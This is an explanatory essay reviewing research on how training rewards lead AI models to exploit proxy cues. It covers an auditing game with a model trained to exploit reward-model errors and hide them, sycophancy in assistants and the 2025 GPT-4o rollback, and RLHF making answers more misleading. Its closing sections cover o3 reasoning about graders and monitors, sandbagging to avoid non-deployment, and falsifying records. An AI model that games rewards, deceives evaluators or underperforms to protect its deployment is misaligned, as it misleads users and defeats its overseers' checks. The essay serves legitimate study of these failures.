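The repeated sentence is perhaps the most worrying of the four cues, because it has nothing to do with quality and still changed the rating of an identical picture by more than half a point. The letters had a much weaker effect, possibly because one letter changes the input so little. Their effect on the correlations is small and comes from a single pair of models, so chance could account for much of it. But the effect is probably real, because changing the letter changed the rating of the same picture by 0.11 in the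 model trained with matching letters and by less than 0.01 in its control.

Some of this reliance existed before training. The untrained model scored 0.823 when the attached preliminary ratings were aligned and −0.315 when they were reversed. Training with matching ratings strengthened the reliance. Training with shuffled ratings nearly eliminated it, and some remedies use this idea deliberately. The same may be true of sycophancy, since Casper and colleagues noted that models show it before RLHF. Even if a model tends to follow stated opinions early on, training could greatly strengthen or weaken that tendency, depending on whether it rewards following them.

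Reading the reasoning a model writes before giving its rating may not reveal that it used a cue, because the rating may not depend on that reasoning. *Of Chains and Gains* tested this dependence in a separate experiment, without planted cues, by replacing the model's reasoning about one picture with its reasoning about another. The untrained model's correlation with the human ratings fell from 0.601 to 0.053, so its ratings had followed the text. After training with the same kind of reward, the correlation fell only from 0.893 to 0.809. The trained model still wrote plausible reasoning, but its ratings mostly did not depend on it. A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, depended on its reasoning more.

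### Searching for a fault without knowing what it is

Unlike Li and colleagues, developers who inspect a real model usually don't know which cue to reverse. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) reports an exercise at Anthropic that imitated this situation.

The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as scoring recipes more highly when they contain chocolate, or marking down answers that recommend seeing a doctor. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on artificial news stories, abstracts and memos that described these errors as real. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors, and left the other five out of this stage to see how it would respond to them.

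After the training, the model also exploited those five more often. It even exploited errors that it first read about in a news article within a conversation. For instance, when an article reported that reward models favour blocks of computer code, the model added a pointless code block to its answer to an unrelated question. It did this less when the article attributed the same kind of preference to other groups, such as mathematicians. A version not trained on the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour.

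Haiku learned to produce whatever its information indicated reward models score highly, and it could apply this to preferences that nobody had rewarded. This was more general than the single habit learned by the robot that held its claw in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues' human simulator would work in a similar way to Haiku, by predicting the judge instead of describing the world.

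The researchers also trained the model not to reveal any of this when questioned. Then they gave it to four teams who knew nothing about its training. The model showed an odd behaviour: it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this behaviour to errors in reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors.

| Team | Access | How it found the cause | Researcher-hours to the discovery |
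|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's internals and training data | Inspected internal features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's internals and training data | Inspected internal features and scripted the start of answers | 31 |
| 3 | As above, but without the tool for internal features | Scripted the start of answers, then searched the data for keywords | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

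Teams 1 and 2 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate them most. A researcher on Team 1, working alone, entered a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviour and looked at which features became active. One of them led the researcher to the invented documents. Team 3 wrote the opening of a private note about what the model should not mention and let the model continue it. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which would have led the team straight to the documents. The team had found them slightly earlier by luck, because the program that wrote the documents kept reusing the same invented names.

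Every successful team found the answer by finding the documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts in the main training data they received. This limits what we can learn from the exercise about real audits, because if raters favor confident answers, no memo in the training data explains it. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that an ordinary search by meaning, which doesn't involve the model, ranked one of the documents 20th when given Team 1's sentence. The sparse autoencoder did better in some later tests, for example when starting from a recipe with unwanted chocolate in it, but the people running those tests knew the answer.

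Team 4's failure is also hard to interpret. The team named fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours, although the model would describe the Oxford study in detail when asked about it by name. Lack of access to the training data was probably the deciding factor, since the team could not rule out that somebody had trained each oddity in directly. But this was also the only team from outside Anthropic, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of these two differences.

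Later work suggests that how hard a planted fault is to find depends heavily on how researchers plant it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose internals are public. Asking the original model to continue a story about a misbehaving assistant had exposed its secret in 11.4% of attempts, but this almost never worked on the copy, perhaps because the copy was trained more thoroughly in concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when the model exploited the errors, but they ran no new contest, so it is unclear whether a team would have noticed it. *AuditBench* (2026) describes 56 models with planted behaviours that Anthropic has since released. Models that learned their behaviour from artificial documents were easier to audit than those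 that learned it from demonstrations. Human ratings resemble demonstrations more than documents, because they show what people reward without explaining it.

### What planting a cue leaves open

In all the planted cases, the researchers chose which cue would predict the reward and how well. The fall from 0.88 to about zero occurred with a cue that matched quality on 90% of the training pictures. Nobody knows whether a typical set of ratings contains a cue that strong or dozens of weaker ones, and the experiment would have had much the same result either way. The chocolate recipes are an extreme case, since the researchers who invented them had no evidence that any reward model gives higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

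Researchers can also plant only the cues they think of. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag and the blue strips only by looking at what the programs were using, and a team planting a plausible cue in pictures of aeroplanes would probably not have chosen the padding. These two discoveries don't show how common such cues are in other collections. To learn that, researchers have to examine ratings and reward models that nobody has tampered with. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) did this in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* and found that a leading public reward model often favoured answers with redundant spacing.

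## Measurements of what human raters reward

Developers keep raters' comparisons, so researchers can search them for proxy features that nobody planted. They can count how often people chose the longer or more agreeable of two answers, then check whether reward models trained on such choices also give those answers higher scores. The best-known study of this kind tried to explain sycophancy.

### Assistants that followed their users

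Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The developers of all five had used human feedback in training. In each of four tasks, the user's messages contained a cue to what the user believed or wanted:

- **Feedback.** The user asked for comments on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, and sometimes added "I really like" or "I really dislike" it, or claimed or denied having written it. The assistants commented more favourably on texts that the user liked or had written, and less favourably on texts the user disliked.
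- **Challenge.** After the assistant answered a question, the user doubted the answer and asked whether it was sure. GPT-4 then changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 86% of the time. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- **Suggested answer.** The user suggested an answer but claimed to be unsure of it. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 the worst affected and GPT-4 the least.
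- **Wrong poet.** The user asked for an analysis of a famous poem and named the wrong author. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name.

The poem task is the clearest case of a live cue, because the researchers first checked that every assistant could name the right poet. This also distinguishes the assistants from Hans, who could not answer without his cue.

The challenge task is harder to interpret because "are you sure?" gives an assistant a reason to reconsider, and one that never reconsidered would not correct its mistakes. But accuracy fell on most of the question sets, even when the researchers counted only answers in which the assistant had stated at least 95% confidence. All five assistants are now several generations old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

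### Which features predicted a rater's choice

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the source of this behaviour in HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons that Anthropic had gathered from crowdworkers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used these labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen:

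P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are about equal. Each α is a weight that the researchers estimated from the raters' choices. If the answers differ only in that A has more of a feature with weight 0.24, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.24), or 56%.

The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature moved the prediction more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. Agreement with the user's beliefs had the largest effect, followed by an authoritative tone, which the researchers defined as confident or forceful and possibly lacking in nuance. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. When the researchers repeated the analysis without some of the data or features, agreement always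 had one of the largest effects, though an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one.

Raters therefore rewarded both agreement and truth, and the preference for agreement was mild. Part of that apparent preference may have other causes. If GPT-4 missed some factual errors, or if agreeable answers were better in a way that none of the 23 features covered, the formula's estimate for agreement would include those effects.

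### Well-written errors against corrections

To test agreement against truth, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared a short denial without reasons, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception. For the sun, the sycophantic answer claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make it look white. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

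The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the short denial 95% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a preference for sycophancy than it seems, because the denial gave no reasons and almost any full reply might have scored higher. The correction that included an explanation is a fairer comparison. It usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

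Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They also tended to choose the correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so the sycophantic answers did not flatter their own beliefs. People who held the misconceptions might choose those answers more often. On the other hand, each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096, and few ordinary answers are as persuasive.

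The researchers also measured what happened when they selected or trained for high scores. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With Claude 2's reward model, increasing N made the chosen answers less sycophantic on the suggested-answer and wrong-poet tasks. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, sycophancy rose on the feedback and wrong-poet tasks. In another assistant, trained against a different reward model, sycophancy rose on the feedback and suggested-answer tasks.

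When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before the conversation being scored, the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. This means that without the request, the model had not selected truthful answers that it could identify.

Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues think that earlier training on text and example answers probably contributes too. They add that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it, but this one did not. They conclude that human preferences are one of several causes, and their evidence would not support a much stronger claim.

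### Agreement with users who are right

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in three datasets: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models; and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. In 92% of 299 test examples, the grader and most human judges gave the same verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate.

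| Collection | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The HH-RLHF figure is close to Sharma and colleagues' 56%, although the new count does not control for other features.

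Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and mostly found where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 4 in Community Alignment. But the Chatbot Arena results don't fit this conclusion well, because the largest difference listed for that dataset, 23.4 points, is for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where agreement is sycophantic. For the same claims, the difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Some of these categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so the exact figures are uncertain.

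The contrast between datasets may come from how people were asked for their preferences. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever answer they like, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers imagined they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values, which may have made its annotators think harder about whether to endorse a claim.

If most users in a dataset are right, raters have good reason to choose answers that agree with the user. A reward model trained on those choices may then learn to score agreement itself more highly, just as the two-input learner came to rely on its cue. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not fit a reward model to test it.

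### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

A reward model can differ from the people it is supposed to imitate, so it helps to show both the same answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one of these features, then rewrite the result to remove it. Because both of the versions they compared were rewrites, the side effects of rewriting did not favour either one.

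For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers compared these verdicts with the scores of four reward models and the choices of three commercial chatbots acting as judges.

The results depended heavily on the feature:

- **Lists.** The models preferred answers formatted as lists 89.5% of the time. People liked them about as much as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.
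- **Length.** The models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time, and the chatbots in particular favoured length more than people did.
- **Jargon and vagueness.** The reward models favoured both much more often than people did. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs, so a coin toss would have predicted people's choices better.
- **Flattery.** The reward models favoured flattering answers about as often as people did, though often not in the same pairs. The chatbots chose them 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

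Averaged over the five features, people slightly disfavored exaggeration of the feature (a correlation of −0.12 between the amount of the feature and their choices), while a reward model moderately favored it (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data for the source of the difference. When only one of two answers used a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, barely a preference. Jargon may tend to come with expertise in ordinary answers, and the raters may have been rewarding the expertise. The rewritten answers had the jargon without extra expertise, and the reward models still scored them highly.

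Instructing raters to ignore formatting might reduce reward models' preference for lists, which people share. It would do little about jargon, because people already judged jargon more sensibly than the reward models did. The evidence is thin in places, since there were only 100 pairs per feature, all the questions were in English, and those used to test vagueness all concerned research on language technology.

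A preference for length has also carried over into trained policies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Prasann Singhal and colleagues in which a policy trained on upvotes from the question site Stack Exchange wrote longer answers of lower quality. Developers have tried many ways of removing the effect of length from reward models, partly because length is easy to measure.

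### How training enlarges a small bias

Sharma and colleagues' 56% corresponds to a difference in reward of about 0.24. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time before training, which is odds of 1 to 4, and endorsing the claim scores 0.24 higher than correcting it. The best policy multiplies those odds by e^(0.24/β), where β is again the strength of the KL penalty.

| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | False claims endorsed after training |
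|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 122 | 97% |

The rows differ only in how strong the optimisation is. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues named the general problem reward model overoptimisation. With enough optimisation, a policy's score can keep improving while its real quality gets worse.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. For a given penalty, the change depends on whether sycophantic answers are more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers, and on how often that model gives sycophantic answers at all. If it endorsed false claims 0.1% of the time instead of 20%, training with a penalty of 0.1 would raise that to only about 1.1%. A model that is confident of the facts before RLHF therefore has much less sycophancy to amplify.

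The example leaves out raters' preference for truthful answers, which gives a correction some reward that an endorsement does not get. If truthfulness and agreement were worth the same, they would cancel out and the 20% would not change. If truthfulness were worth more, training would reduce sycophancy. This may be why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others.

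Even a reward model that scores corrections higher on average can make endorsements more common under strong optimisation. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while one endorsement in twenty is especially persuasive and scores 3, and the rest score 0. The average endorsement then scores only 0.15. With β at 1, training reduces endorsements from 20% to 15%. With β at 0.2, it raises them to over 99%, because the policy concentrates on the few persuasive ones. A developer who tested only the average scores, or only the lightly trained policy, would miss the problem.

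These formulas describe the best possible policy for a given reward, and real training only approximates it. Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments on several models and datasets, and found that rewards were often higher for agreement with false claims and that this predicted which way behaviour moved.

### From a preference to a cause

To find out whether a preference for agreement causes sycophancy, researchers have to change the preference and train again.

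Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges in place of people. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For each value they trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge whose marking instructions emphasised the value and one with a judge whose instructions emphasised its opposite. Some of the instructions, which another AI model had written, openly favoured agreement. For example, those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users' factual errors.

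After 10 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise a value agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values. A preference in the judge can therefore cause sycophancy, and the effect grows with training. But the effect was small, even though the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. The average rate was 39.9% with the values emphasised and 37.9% with a neutral judge. Because the judges were AI models, the experiment also doesn't measure how much sycophancy human raters cause. OpenAI did blame user feedback, among other things, for a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, but that is the company's account of its own mistake, not an experimental result.

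### People judging answers before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF to find out whether the training made the answers more correct or only more convincing.

In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to votes in Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. There were too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They had noticed that people checking programs mostly wrote a few simple tests, and this reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's.

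The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers to questions about a passage, and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

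| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, judges ended up choosing the wrong one of two answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

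Carelessness doesn't explain the decline, because the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the readers under either reward model, and for nine of the ten programmers.

The trained model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs were harder to read. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test a judge had written, whereas incorrect programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward was responsible, because the training method was otherwise the same.

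### The passage that the reward model never saw

Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reading task had been almost impossible to learn. Both reward models scored the arguments without seeing the passage, so they could not check whether an answer was right. The policy saw only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of passages that averaged about 5,000. The researchers had GPT-4o check these shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 89% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. When the reward came from Chatbot Arena votes, accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is what guessing would give.

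The critics repeated the training for that version of the task, but gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switched to a newer base model, Llama 3.1, and had the policy explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy then rose to about 70%. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original policy could not learn to answer correctly. The drop in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or the original prompts.

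Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed reward was part of the design. They argued that a real rater with limited time can't check a long article either, and that many developers who lack the computing power for long texts also shorten them. They also pointed out that they had never rewarded the model for deceiving people or instructed it to do so.

The reply is reasonable for the reward model, because Lang and colleagues' theory is about raters who see only part of what they are judging. It works less well for the policy, because hiding the passage from the policy only prevents it from earning reward by being right and does not imitate a weakness in raters. The paper also had not mentioned either restriction, although it described the training as standard practice.

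The criticism does not change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after training. A policy can therefore learn to persuade human readers from a reward model that cannot check the facts. But the size of the effect in the reading task is weak evidence about RLHF where both models have the information they need. The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether the corrected policy would still mislead people.

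The programming result is better supported, although the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics doubted that this explained most of the effect, but they didn't rerun the task. The reward for this task came from a fixed rule based on how people check programs, rather than from anyone's ratings.

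## Observation of language models in use and under test

Wen and colleagues trained their models for study, so they could compare the same model before and after training. Developers of a released model often have to work backwards from behaviour that users have already noticed. OpenAI had to do this in the spring of 2025, when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT after a few days because the model had become too sycophantic.

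### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

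OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company thinks that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

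Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and each of two new signals scores it 2 points above. If one new signal gets 20% of the weight, the flattering answer still scores lower overall, by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If both new signals get 20% each, it scores higher by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points, and training starts to favour flattery.

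Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, and an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users. Both went well. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

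The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and how much people used the model. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also the new reward signal, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the test for the same reason it had done well in training. The expert testers had at least a chance of noticing it, because they were asking whether the model behaved as it should.

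A proxy feature explains the case best. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the model learned that preference from the new signal. A live cue probably played a part too, because the user's message and the memory of earlier conversations can reveal what the user thinks. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Neither account contains evidence of an expectation effect.

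OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much each change contributed. Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but the rollback reversed every change at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them, and neither account reports such a comparison. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became. Its admission that it overruled its own testers is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

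The emphasis on several causes also fits the small effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues got by changing an AI judge's values. One mild preference in the reward may have little effect unless something that restrained it has also weakened.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, block releases over poor behaviour even when the metrics are good, take hands-on testing more seriously, and let some users try early versions and comment on them. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with answers that users like at first but later find annoying, though it would help less with users who still enjoy flattery after months.

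### When the person asking knows the answer

The closest parallel to Hans can occur within a single conversation, without any training. A user who knows the answer to a problem rejects the model's attempts until it produces the right one, and then concludes that the model solved the problem.

In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, criticised studies in which a person keeps prompting a language model until its plan works. He argued that the model only makes guesses and the person steers it towards the right one, "even if they didn't set out to do so deliberately", so the credit belongs to the person. He and his colleagues had tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a standard planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks, and it had produced correct plans about 30% of the time. Its accuracy fell steeply when they disguised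 the names of the objects and actions, a change that ordinary planning software handles easily. Kambhampati concluded that the model was retrieving likely-looking plans.

He aimed the objection at "chain of thought" prompting, which is an odd choice because the term usually means asking a model to write out its steps, and that doesn't require knowing the answer. The objection is much stronger against repeated prompting. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who rejects every wrong answer will get a right one within five attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), without ever giving a hint. This is even easier on yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and changes its answer whenever someone doubts it. Its score rises to 100% if the user doubts only the wrong answers, but falls to 40% if the user doubts every answer.

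*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found a similar problem in earlier studies of self-correction. Those studies had reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them, but the experimenters had used the correct answer to decide when the reviewing should stop. When GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models had to decide for themselves whether to keep an answer, accuracy fell on every benchmark.

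*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In one condition, each model reviewed its first answer without help. In the other, it received automatic feedback on whether that answer was right, without revealing the correct one. This feedback raised accuracy by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o.

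Much of the gain came from leaving right answers alone. When models learned that an answer was right, they kept it at least 97% of the time. Learning that an answer was wrong helped less. Most models corrected wrong answers less often than a baseline for mere reshuffling would predict, and only the strongest showed a real ability to correct themselves. The benefit is surprisingly close to what Hans got from his questioners, who told him only when to stop. But Hans could answer almost nothing without the signal, whereas these models gained a few points on top of what they could already do.

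Both experiments replaced the person with a rule or a fixed message, so they measure how much it helps to know whether an answer is right, but not what people reveal unintentionally. A person who knows the answer may also ask about the one block that is in the wrong place, or sound more interested when the model gets close. A direct test would give the same problems to two groups of people, tell only one group the answers, and have someone else score the results. It would also have to count failed attempts, since a user who reports only the final attempt makes the model look better than it is.

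A prompter can't give away the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. If a model proves an open conjecture and software verifies the proof, the model has passed a test "without knowledge," meaning one in which the prompter doesn't know the answer. The prompter may still deserve some credit for choosing a promising problem or abandoning a bad approach.

Such a result would be consistent with much of Kambhampati's position. He recommended using models to generate ideas and an external program to check them, which is roughly how a model works with a proof checker. But according to PPC Land's *Large language models lack true reasoning capabilities, researchers argue*, he made a stronger claim in April 2025, writing that models cannot go beyond humanity's "knowledge closure". A verified solution to an open problem counts against this claim. He could reply that the solution was already implicit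 in what people knew, but then it is hard to see what mathematical discovery could refute him. His measurements of GPT-4 are also too old to be strong evidence about current models.

### Models that reason about their graders

A language model can also respond to being tested even when the tester gives no cues, because some of its training data describes how people test and train models. In a study from September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training. o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could count how often it mentioned being tested.

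*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) later traced these remarks to a part of the training that rewarded the model for solving problems and came before any safety training. On tests of whether the model behaved as its developers intended, the share of answers in which it mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over this part of the training, which included no such tests. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

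The researchers also counted a wider category they call metagaming, which covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test. In one case, the model had been told not to use code for a calculation. It considered whether anyone would notice, decided that a monitor would see the code, and obeyed. In another, it wondered whether hidden tests would expose how it had got around a requirement. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where reasoning length hardly changed.

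Sometimes the model found something very like a live cue. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a request for a random odd number in which a stray block of data showed that a grader would reward even ones. A late version of the model gave an even number. They chose this example for its clarity, so it is not evidence of how often this happens. In their tests for this kind of behaviour, though, two versions of the model took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of runs.

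Models' written reasoning probably shows only part of their awareness of being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These signs appeared even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about the grader increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

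Some of this reasoning remains in the released model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the model at the end of its problem-solving training with the o3 OpenAI released. In a scenario with an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a scenario that gives the model an incentive to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification and other misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

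The second result could mean that safety training stopped the model from taking graders into account, or only that the model stopped writing about them. A commission that watched Hans closely in 1904, before Pfungst's experiments, and saw no signals was in a similar position. In ordinary use, metagaming seems to be rare. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT conversations, and in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its programming assistant. These figures also cover only what the models wrote.

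### Scheming or demand characteristics

OpenAI and Apollo Research built their scenarios to study scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to cooperate. A scheming model would need to consider what its testers will notice.

Orne's demand characteristics, the clues from which volunteers guess what an experimenter hopes to find, suggest an explanation that doesn't require a hidden goal. A model has read about reward models and safety tests before its own training starts, much as a volunteer might have read the experimenter's earlier papers. This knowledge doesn't make the model want reward. But when a task resembles a test, the model may reason about what the test's designers are looking for, and where the scoring is imperfect, a good guess earns more reward than simply doing the task. Reinforcement learning then makes this reasoning more common, as it does any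 behavior that earns reward. On this account, the behavior results from training working as designed on a model that already knew something about training.

The two explanations make different predictions:

| Situation | If the model is scheming | If it is guessing what the test wants |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing suggests a test | It still pursues its goal | It reasons less about tests |
| Someone credibly assures it that this is not a test | It may pursue its goal, or suspect a trick | It reasons less about tests |
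| Researchers compare many models | The reasoning increases with how persistently a model pursues goals | The reasoning increases with ability and knowledge of AI training |

These predictions overlap. A schemer that finds no sign of a test also has little reason to think about tests, so researchers would have to examine its actions instead of counting its remarks about tests. The second comparison fails if the model doesn't believe the assurance. Ability and persistence may well increase together, which would invalidate the third comparison. A more promising proposal is to make the scoring conflict with the task and to teach the model about the scoring through training documents instead of the prompt.

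Some evidence counts against the simplest version of the demand-characteristics account. Schoen and Nitishinskaya used two versions of a question-and-answer test. In the first, they told the model that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment, and in the second, that scoring below it would. Both versions contained the same obvious clue, because both told the model that it was being evaluated. Reasoning about evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version, where the model had an incentive to do badly on purpose.

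The released o3 also did badly on purpose in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% at the end of its problem-solving training. The researchers think the threat to its deployment was at least part of the reason, and the behaviour persisted when they varied the scenario. A preference for being deployed would be more like a goal of the model's own than a guess about the test.

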